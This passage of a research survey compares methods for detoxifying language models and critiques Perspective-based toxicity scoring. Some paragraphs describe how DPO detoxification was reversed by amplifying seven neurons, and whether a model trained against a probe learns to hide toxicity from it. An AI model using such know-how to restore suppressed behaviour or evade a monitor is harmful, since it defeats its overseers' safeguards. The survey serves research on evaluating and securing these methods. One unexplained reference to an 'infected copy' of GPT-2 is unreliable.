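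Prompted self-correction produces harmless text more simply than SRD, because it needs no signal list or repeated checks. Very few of the self-corrected answers from Zhang and colleagues' models scored as toxic, and none of SRD's rewrites for the same 3,000 prompts did. For two of the four models, the difference is about two texts. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the self-corrected texts, so the simpler method might work just as well.

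### Does the training carry over?

In the one test on a different collection, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 4,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox to continue.

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ParaDetox prompts | Toxic ratio |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.16% |
| SRD, trained on ToxiGen prompts | 7.30% |
| COUNT, trained on ParaDetox pairs | 6.63% |
| SRD, trained on ParaDetox prompts | 6.38% |

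Training SRD on ToxiGen reduced toxicity by 76% on ToxiGen but by only 20% on ParaDetox prompts. Zhang and colleagues generously call this strong generalisation. However, training on ParaDetox prompts reduced toxicity on them by only 30%, so about two-thirds of the possible gain carried over. SRD seems to be less effective on these prompts in general. COUNT, which trains directly on the human rewrites, did about as well as SRD, differing by roughly ten outputs.

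All these toxic ratios rely on Perspective, which is a particular problem with ToxiGen. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed part of the dataset to mislead toxicity classifiers, and show examples that fooled Perspective and similar tools. If the rewrites only make a stereotype politer, the trained model may learn to do the same and still get a much better score. Zhang and colleagues did not have people read the trained models' outputs.

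The training hardly improved the judgement it relied on. On the ImplicitHate tweets, the AUC of Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 0.689 to 0.709.

### Choosing pairs by activations

Toxicity judgements can also come from a model's activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the base model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to select the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

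The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and to 11% when an outside text classifier picked the pairs instead. With 100 test prompts and one training run per method, a gap of three replies is weak evidence that the classifier picks better pairs. The comparison also favours the classifier, because it scored the test replies. Wehner and Fritz had trained the probe on 500 replies labelled by the same classifier, so the probe was not independent of it.

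In this test, training a model against a probe did not teach it to hide toxicity from the probe, which had been their main worry. New probes still detected toxic replies after the training, with an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.770 after training with the classifier's pairs.

Researchers disagree about whether a detoxified model should keep its internal representation of toxicity. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) argues for removing the features that distinguish toxic text, because DPO only changes how likely the model is to write it. The paper reports that removing them makes detoxification more robust to jailbreaks and later retraining. But a model without those features might also be unable to recognise toxicity, and so unable to judge its own output.

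## How self-detoxification compares with training-based detoxification

The most common training-based method in these comparisons is DAPT, which trains a model further on text selected for low toxicity. It did worse than self-debiasing in a 2021 comparison by Schick and colleagues, who measured the average share of continuations with each of six unwanted attributes. It did better than self-debiasing in a 2023 comparison by Leong and colleagues, who measured expected maximum toxicity.

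| Test | Untreated | DAPT | Self-debiasing | Toxification reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, GPT2-XL, challenging subset | 39.4% | 32.8% | 28.8% (λ = 10), 17.6% (λ = 100) | not yet invented |
| 2023, GPT2-Large, non-toxic prompts | 0.457 | 0.331 | 0.355 (λ = 100) | 0.329 |
| 2023, GPT2-Large, toxic prompts | 0.759 | 0.558 | 0.623 (λ = 100) | 0.607 |

The amount of clean text may explain part of the change. Schick and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on 10,000 web documents that Perspective scored below 25% for every unwanted attribute. They made three passes in batches of 512, or only about 60 weight updates if each document was one training example. The usual recipe, from Gehman and colleagues, keeps the least toxic 2% of about 7.5 million documents, or 150,000. If Leong and colleagues followed it, they trained on 15 times as many clean documents.

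The way the models generated text probably mattered too. Schick and colleagues used beam search, which favours the most likely continuations. After a provocative prompt, these may still be toxic even if DAPT has made them somewhat less likely. Leong and colleagues sampled words at random, so any drop in the probability of toxic words reduces toxic output.

Self-debiasing was roughly equally effective in both tests, after allowing for the 2023 test's use of the worst of 25 continuations. The ranking therefore seems to have changed mainly because DAPT did better. In the 2023 test, however, DAPT's text had higher perplexity than text from toxification reversal.

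### Training on Perspective's scores

DAPT trains a model to imitate harmless text written by people, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring text it generates itself. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compared two reinforcement learning methods on GPT2-Large, using Perspective's scores as the reward.

One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. It usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. The other was their own method, Quark, which avoids the second network by repeating three steps:

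1. The model continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores the continuations.
2. A program sorts all the continuations so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own label, a special token.
3. The model trains on the continuations, each with its group's label in front, and then writes new ones with the label of the least toxic group.

For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and its label $r_k$, training maximises

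$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \text{KL}\big(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta\big)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to write text that matches a given label. The second term keeps its next-word probabilities close to those of the original model, $P_0$. After training, a program puts the least toxic group's label in front of every prompt.

Ko and colleagues include both methods in their 2025 comparison, where SASA has by far the lowest toxicity. They copied the figures for the older methods from Deng and Raffel. The table shows Ko and colleagues' comparison beside Lu and colleagues' original one.

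| GPT2-Large, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, 2022 table | 2025 table | Perplexity, 2022 table | 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.527 | 0.327 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.218 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.196 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| SASA, β = 500 | – | 0.083 | – | 12.1 |

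The toxicity scores for the untreated model, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT are about a third lower in the newer table, while those for PPO and Quark are the same in both. The lower scores probably come from a newer version of Perspective. If rescoring lowered Quark's figure by the same proportion, it would be about 0.12 or 0.13, and SASA's lead would be much smaller.

The perplexities are not comparable either. SASA raised perplexity by 83%, from 6.6 to 12.1, while Quark raised it by 10%, from 11.3 to 12.5. SASA cut expected maximum toxicity by 75% and Quark by 63%, each relative to the untreated model in its own test. Quark therefore achieved most of SASA's reduction with a much smaller loss of fluency. DAPT also reduced fluency less than its perplexity of 31.2 in the table suggests, because that figure comes from an earlier test in which untreated GPT2-Large scored 25.5.

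Perspective supplied both Quark's reward and its test scores, which gave Quark an advantage. Its gains carried over to story prompts from another source, where toxicity probability fell from 61.0% to 1.8%. The evidence from human raters is weaker. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than the untreated model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark tied with both DAPT and PPO, as raters judged its text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%.

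By Perspective's scores, Quark's toxicity probability was 3.5% and DAPT's was 36.0%. If all prompts were equally risky, these figures would mean that about 0.1% of Quark's continuations and 1.8% of DAPT's were toxic. People comparing ordinary continuations would seldom see a toxic one from either model. The tie therefore suggests that the large gap in scores makes little difference to typical text, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

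### Training on the model's own text

DAPT can also use text that the model writes itself. Wang, Ping and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022). They used five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus, and called the method self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training (SGEAT).

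In the best version, the model first writes documents without any prompt. Wang and colleagues used Perspective to select the least toxic and cut each in half. The model then wrote new endings for the first halves, which tend to lead to harmless text. From 100,000 such documents, the researchers kept the 50,000 that Perspective scored as least toxic and trained the model on them, compared with the 150,000 documents used for DAPT.

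| Parameters | Toxicity probability, untreated | DAPT | SGEAT | Perplexity, untreated | DAPT | SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.8 | 18.0 | 19.6 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.2 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

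SGEAT reduced toxicity more than DAPT at every model size with a third as much text, though it raised perplexity more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's own text covers what it is likely to write, so training on it changes the relevant probabilities more directly. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on human-written Jigsaw comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic raised its toxicity probability from 59% to 61%, probably because those comments were still more toxic on average than the other training texts.

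SGEAT used text generated by the model but relied on Perspective to judge its toxicity. Some of the reduction in toxicity may not depend on judging the text at all. *UniDetox* reports that training other models on text sampled from GPT-2 XL, without selecting for low toxicity, also made them less toxic. One possible reason is that nucleus sampling leaves out the least likely words, so a model trained on sampled text learns to use them less.

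The untreated models were about equally toxic at every size, which suggests that toxicity depends on the training text rather than the number of parameters. But larger models were harder to detoxify. SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and by 16 in the largest. The largest model was trained at half the learning rate of the others, which may partly explain its smaller reduction, but the reductions also shrank with size among the other models.

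More training made the largest model less toxic but could also weaken its language ability. Doubling the generated text lowered its toxicity probability from 43% to 41% and hardly changed perplexity. Going through the original text five times instead of three lowered it to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.6 and average accuracy on nine language tasks fell from 62.6% to 58.8%. Training only small extra layers, called adapters, and leaving the original weights unchanged brought the toxicity probability to 41% at a lower perplexity of 7.2.

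Training-based detoxification still worked on a model with 530 billion parameters, whereas self-debiasing largely failed on the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, though different teams ran the two tests.

Wang and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the most toxic continuations from 19 original and detoxified models. The models' average human and Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the crowdworkers' ratings broadly matched Perspective's on which models were more toxic.

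On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, SGEAT reduced toxicity probability to 37% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.4% compared with 54.3% for the untreated model. Two other methods work while the model generates text. Rejection sampling, which generates up to four continuations and uses Perspective to choose among them, reduced toxicity probability to 39%. DExperts reduced it to 18%, but nearly doubled perplexity and lowered average accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below that of the untreated model with a tenth as many parameters.

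### What training changes inside the model

A trained model may write less toxic text because it has lost the ability to write abuse, or because it no longer uses that ability. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined these two explanations in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by studying GPT2-Medium before and after DPO.

They studied the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, which follow the attention heads in each layer. If $x$ is the current vector for a token, a block adds

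$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

to it. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to $x$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to $x$ in proportion. The function $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers roughly as they are and turns most negative ones into values near zero. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose values make swear words and insults more likely.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score on the challenging subset from 0.453 to 0.208 while barely changing the weights. The toxic neurons' keys and values stayed practically the same, but many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream $x$ that made these neurons respond less.

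For example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the current vector is (2, 1), so its response is 2. If DPO shifts the vector to (0.2, 1), the response falls to 0.2 and the neuron adds only a tenth as much toxicity. Multiplying its key by 10 would bring the response back to 2.

Lee and colleagues undid DPO's detoxification using seven neurons. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above the untreated model's, and perplexity did not rise. DPO had therefore left the model able to write toxic text, and anyone with access to the weights could bring that behaviour back. Zhang and colleagues also use DPO for Self-Reflective Detoxification, so the same may be true of their models.

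Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but disputed the role of the toxic neurons. In four models, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their responses to the levels seen after DPO. This produced only 2% to 24% of DPO's effect, which suggests that DPO doesn't work mainly by quieting these neurons.

The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, about half of them pushed the text further towards toxicity and half pushed it away, with a net effect away from toxicity. This is consistent with the experiment with seven neurons, because amplifying a few neurons can make a model toxic even if DPO worked mostly through others.

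Both teams also compared DPO with changing activations directly, without training the language model. They trained a probe on Jigsaw comments to find a toxic direction, then subtracted that direction from the activations as the model generated text. In Lee and colleagues' test, this lowered toxicity to 0.245 at almost the same perplexity as DPO. The comparison is unusually fair because Lee's team had used the same probe to generate the toxic half of DPO's training pairs.

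Yang and colleagues added a finer method that adjusts individual neurons, lowering the responses of those that add toxicity and raising those of neurons that counteract it. The table shows the mildest of their three settings, with toxicity scored by Detoxify.

| Model | Untreated | DPO | Subtracting the toxic direction | Adjusting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.203 |
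| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.125 |

Adjusting neurons reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO on every model and gave lower perplexity. But the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped 6% to 11% less with the real text than after DPO, so they lost some quality. The results suggest that training does not inherently reduce toxicity further, at least when both methods use the same outside labels.

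### Stopping toxicity during training

Developers could also try to keep a model from learning toxic language. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) use influence functions to look for the parts of the training text that make a model toxic. These functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a piece of training text were given slightly more weight in training.

Simply deleting the most influential documents worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the training data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third, but raised perplexity by 21%. IF-Guide therefore scores single tokens:

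$$S = (g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{safe}})^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the change in the weights' loss gradient from one training token, and $g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients for toxic and harmless text examples. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ removes the influence of common words that matter for any text.

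The program marks at most 2% of the tokens, including those right next to high-scoring ones. During training, the model learns to give the marked tokens a low probability and to predict the others as usual. Coalson and colleagues report up to 10 times less toxicity than with ordinary training, and up to 3 times less than with DPO or RAD. They also found no toxic direction in the trained models' activations, unlike in models detoxified after training.

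These results are best cases from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, trained on one billion tokens. The same classifier, Detoxify, selected the toxic examples and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. Coalson and colleagues first tried to use toxic text from the model itself, but it was too rare and too uniform to be useful, so they used examples from RealToxicityPrompts instead.

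### Cost, access and choice

Training takes a lot of computation once and then adds none to each answer, whereas most self-detoxification methods add computation to every word. Training therefore uses less computation overall once the model has generated enough text. SGEAT's initial computation can be roughly estimated. If its documents are all 1,000 tokens long, the maximum, generating 100,000 of them takes 100 million runs of the model, one per token. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so training three times on half of the documents takes the equivalent of another 450 million runs.

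Self-debiasing with six prefixes adds six runs per token, so it would use the same amount of computation after about 92 million tokens. A service that writes a million 100-token answers a day would reach that total within a day, but a researcher who needs only a few thousand continuations would never reach it.

The extra computation per word varies widely. SASA added little time on Llama-2-7B but made Ko and colleagues' run on GPT2-Large take 38% longer. Wang and colleagues estimate that DExperts makes generation about three times as slow. With the 530-billion-parameter model, PPLM would need 280 graphics processors instead of 16, because it calculates gradients for every word.

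IF-Guide's main computational burden is scoring the training text. With a one-billion-parameter model, scoring a billion tokens takes 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Coalson and colleagues cut this to 7.5 hours with a smaller model and some shortcuts. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 hours, though developers could reuse the scores for other models.

The choice of method depends as much on access as on cost. Training requires the model's weights or a provider that offers training as a service. Someone who can only send text to a model has to rely on prompted self-correction.

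Methods that work during text generation also let each user choose what the model should avoid. With self-debiasing, a user can add or remove an attribute by editing a sentence. Schick and colleagues point out that training may require a separate dataset and model for each desired behaviour. The drawback for safety is that whoever runs the model can switch the method off. Undoing DPO takes more skill, but the seven-neuron experiment shows that it can also be easy.

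Developers can combine the two approaches. In the 2021 test, DAPT alone reduced unwanted output to 83% of the original model's level, and mild self-debiasing alone reduced it to 73%. If the effects were independent, using both would reduce it to 61%, or 24.0% of continuations on average. The measured figure was 25.0%, so self-debiasing worked almost as well on the trained model as on the original, and perplexity hardly rose. Wang and colleagues had a similar result with rejection sampling, which lowered toxicity probability from 37% to 21% in a model already trained with SGEAT.

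## What the toxicity scores measure and what they miss

Most reported gains from self-detoxification are drops in Perspective scores or in the scores of classifiers trained on similar labels. A lower score can mean that a model writes less abuse, but it can also result from the model avoiding certain words or from a change in the scoring tool.

### Agreement with human raters

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings before and after detoxification. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three ways of making it less toxic. The first was to retrain it without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second was to filter its output by generating up to four continuations and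 choosing among them with a separate classifier. The third was to use PPLM.

| Version | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Correlation between Perspective and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
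| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

At least three people rated each of about 300 continuations from each version. As the average Perspective scores fell, the average human ratings mostly fell too, so the methods did reduce toxicity as people see it. Other human evaluations support this, including the 2021 test of self-debiasing and, more weakly, the 2023 test of toxification reversal.

*Whispering Experts* (2024) tested AURA, a method that dampens neurons linked to toxic text. On average, raters found the treated model's continuation less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original model's less toxic in 14%. The split was 37% to 12% for Mistral-7B but only 28% to 23% for GPT2-XL, a gap that chance alone would often produce. The paper marks both results as statistically significant, but it only tested whether the three possible answers, including a tie, were equally common.

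Perspective is less reliable for individual texts than for averages. In Welbl and colleagues' test, the correlation between its scores and the raters' scores fell from 0.49 to 0.17 when they used both filters. Some of this drop is expected, because a correlation usually shrinks when few toxic texts remain among the harmless ones. The recovery to 0.49 with all three methods means little, since that sample contained only three continuations scoring 0.75 or more.

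The raters also disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement). Their instructions didn't specify whether sarcasm, a quoted insult or rudeness towards Nazis counts as toxic, so no scorer could have matched every rater.

### False alarms among the highest scores

After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless according to human raters. Perspective gave 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons and 0.90 to a description of a beer.

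The way Jigsaw scales the scores may help to explain this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises them against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. If a score $s$ is the correct probability for such a dataset, and only a share $\pi$ of a model's outputs is toxic, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If half of a model's outputs are toxic, an output with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic. That chance falls to 50% if a tenth of the outputs are toxic, and to 8% if one in a hundred is. These figures assume that the toxic and harmless outputs otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, which is only roughly true. But they show why false alarms make up a larger share of high scores as a model produces toxic text less often.

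Taking the worst of 25 continuations increases the effect of Perspective's false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for Quark. At such low levels, a difference between two methods may only reflect how often each one triggers false alarms. Many newer models are probably in this range, since *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that most models had low average scores even when answering jailbreaks.

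False alarms are more likely when text contains certain words, such as "gay". In Welbl and colleagues' test, that word appeared in 0.7% of the untreated model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Reducing the score further could therefore mean stopping the model from mentioning gay people.

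### Mistakes that the model and the scorer share

Schick and colleagues counted a model's self-diagnosis as correct when it matched Perspective's label, and then used Perspective to score the detoxified text. If a model and Perspective both treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the model's self-diagnosis will look accurate. Self-debiasing will then make the word rarer and lower the toxicity score, even if every sentence with the word was harmless.

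Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the field. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. When the same tool filters a model's training data and then evaluates the model, the evaluation treats the tool's errors as correct.

The opposite problem arises when a model judges toxicity better than Perspective does. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested Perspective on four hate speech datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless texts.

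| Collection | Type of text | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit hate | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| SBIC | Real posts, implicit hate | 55% | 21.8% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, implicit hate | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Perspective flagged only about 25% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. If its labels were used as the correct answers, a model that recognised every hateful statement would be marked wrong on about 75% of them. Perspective's low detection rate is partly due to the threshold for counting a statement as toxic. It usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones (AUC 0.829), but often still below that threshold.

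Perspective may have missed a smaller share of the toxic text in Zhang and colleagues' test of Self-Reflective Detoxification, which used ToxiGen prompts. If it had missed 75.4% of the toxic continuations, as it did with ToxiGen's own toxic statements, it could have flagged at most about a quarter of the outputs. It flagged 34% to 40% of the untrained models' outputs, so their toxicity must have been easier to detect than that of ToxiGen's statements. The toxicity that remained after training may still have been harder to detect.

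The standard limit of 20 tokens creates other errors. It can cut off the last word, for example after the first three letters of "assistant", and Perspective may then score the fragment as a swear word. It also leaves little context for judging a sentence. Welbl and colleagues repeated their test with up to 100 tokens and removed incomplete sentences. In this version, the strictest training filter lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.37 to 0.04, compared with 0.44 to 0.17 in the standard test. Perspective also tended to agree more with the raters on longer texts.

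### Dialects and the names of minority groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examined whether detoxification makes a model worse at handling the language of minority groups. The researchers applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter to GPT-2 Medium, and measured perplexity on harmless tweets for every method except the filter. One set of tweets was in African American English, and another contained the same messages in the English associated with white Americans. A third set contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

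Detoxification raised perplexity on all three sets, but more for African American English and for tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-associated tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. The untreated model's perplexity was already about three times higher for African American English than for the matching tweets, and GeDi at its strongest tested setting increased that ratio to almost 400. This figure probably exaggerates the practical damage, because a few extremely improbable words can raise the perplexity of a whole text enormously.

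Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with ordinary GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified text less toxic but usually of lower quality, and quality dropped more for African American English. They preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often after African American English prompts as after the other prompts.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labels, which can teach a classifier to treat a group's name as toxic. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a group's name appears in 30 toxic comments and 30 harmless ones. Half of the comments containing the name are then toxic, compared with 10% overall. The name is useful evidence for a classifier that cannot judge what a comment means, but relying on it raises the toxicity scores of the 30 harmless comments.

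Annotators also introduce errors. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators labelled these tweets offensive less often when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

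All four methods that Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested use labelled comments. Self-debiasing doesn't, but GPT-2's web training text also links minority groups with abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues expect prompt-based methods to show similar biases, although they tested none. Mentions of minorities dropped with the infected copy of GPT-2, which fits this prediction.

Welbl and colleagues found that the strictest training filter worsened their model's predictions more for African American English than for white-associated English. But Perspective scores may exaggerate the difference in the model's responses to the two dialects. After detoxification, the toxicity probability based on these scores was 0.22 for prompts in African American English and 0.14 for prompts in white-associated English. Human raters saw no clear difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on 100 continuations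 each.

Filtering the training text also weakened the model's knowledge of toxicity. A toxicity classifier that reads the model's activations saw its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fall from 0.78 to 0.73. Welbl and colleagues warn that this could make self-debiasing less effective. The drop also supports Schick and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs some exposure to bad text to recognise it.

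*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for training text, including toxicity filters. Most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. Preference training can add to the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that the reward models used in this training were about 4% less accurate on average for text in the dialect, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

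The evidence on safety training is mixed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found that when the prompt named the dialect, models still linked it with negative stereotypes after safety fine-tuning. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards adjusted its writing style to the dialect more strongly than the ordinary version did. These studies measured stereotypes and style, so they don't show whether today's detoxification methods cause the loss of quality that Xu, Pathak and colleagues found.

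### Languages other than English

Researchers have tested self-detoxification almost entirely in English. ROSE's Chinese results are an exception, but they measure safety on multiple-choice questions.

Tests suggest that ordinary models are more toxic in languages with less training text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 models with prompts from a collection of 425,000 in 17 languages. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ, the average toxicity score rose from 0.182 in the languages with the most available text to 0.222 in those with the least. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 0.197 to 0.216. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) found more toxic output in Malay, Tamil and Chinese under adversarial prompts, although GPT-4o mini's toxicity stayed low across languages.

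Differences as small as those Jain and colleagues report could come from Perspective, which is stricter in some languages than in others. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that harmless English prompts scored as toxic more often after translation into German, Hindi, Korean or Portuguese than into ten other languages. Perspective can also underrate toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

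Some detoxification carries over from English. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tested models in 17 languages, and a survey, *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), reports that DPO on English data alone reduced toxicity in other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), English-only training worked best for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of two multilingual toxicity tests. The rate of harmful output in low-resource languages was 0.99% after English-only training and 2.16% after training on a balanced mix of languages.

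But *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that such transfer is unreliable, especially for languages with little training text. Models with lower scores can also have other problems that the scores miss. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), some fine-tuned models switched to English when continuing prompts in other languages, and some sentences without slurs were still harmful.

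### Changing scores and copied baselines

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective several times, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, 46% fewer than the 21,744 in the 2020 release. The number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from about 25,000 to 5,228.

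The changes also affected comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark that was less than a year old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking, where first is least toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although the text it had generated was the same.

Copying old toxicity scores into a table beside a new method can mislead readers because Perspective, the tool that produces the scores, has changed. When Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version to rescore published text from UDDIA, a detoxification method, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared the old score with the new one would report a 29% reduction for identical text, about as large as the real gain from toxification reversal on non-toxic prompts.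 Ko and colleagues' comparison of SASA with Quark seems to have this flaw.

The update affected some methods' scores more than others, so no simple correction can fix scores copied from earlier papers. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods and DAPT looked better. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore all the texts they compare.

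### After Perspective closes

That advice will no longer work with Perspective after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers will be unable to rescore old outputs or score new ones comparably. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to check how closely a new tool matches Perspective on the same texts, but not to score a new model's output.

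Hartmann and colleagues want the research community to run a replacement, funded by several institutions. Each version should stay available under its own name, so that the same text always gets the same score from that version. They also want developers to state exactly what the tool measures, test it separately in every language, and design it to account for who is speaking to whom. Scores should show how much people disagree about a text, and affected communities should help define toxicity.

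None of the existing tools meets all these requirements:

- Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw's labels, and they warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name.
- Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harm, but two studies with different definitions are then hard to compare.

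Many researchers may turn to general-purpose language models to judge toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used them instead of Perspective to rate the severity of toxicity in social media posts, and found a fairly strong correlation with human ratings. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark in nine languages, Chinese was the only language in which a purpose-built toxicity classifier matched human ratings better than all the language models did.

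Such judges could bring the circularity back into self-detoxification in another form. If a Llama model revises its own text and a judge built on Llama scores the result, both may fail to detect the same stereotype. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible and disclosing the settings and instructions of any language model used as a judge.
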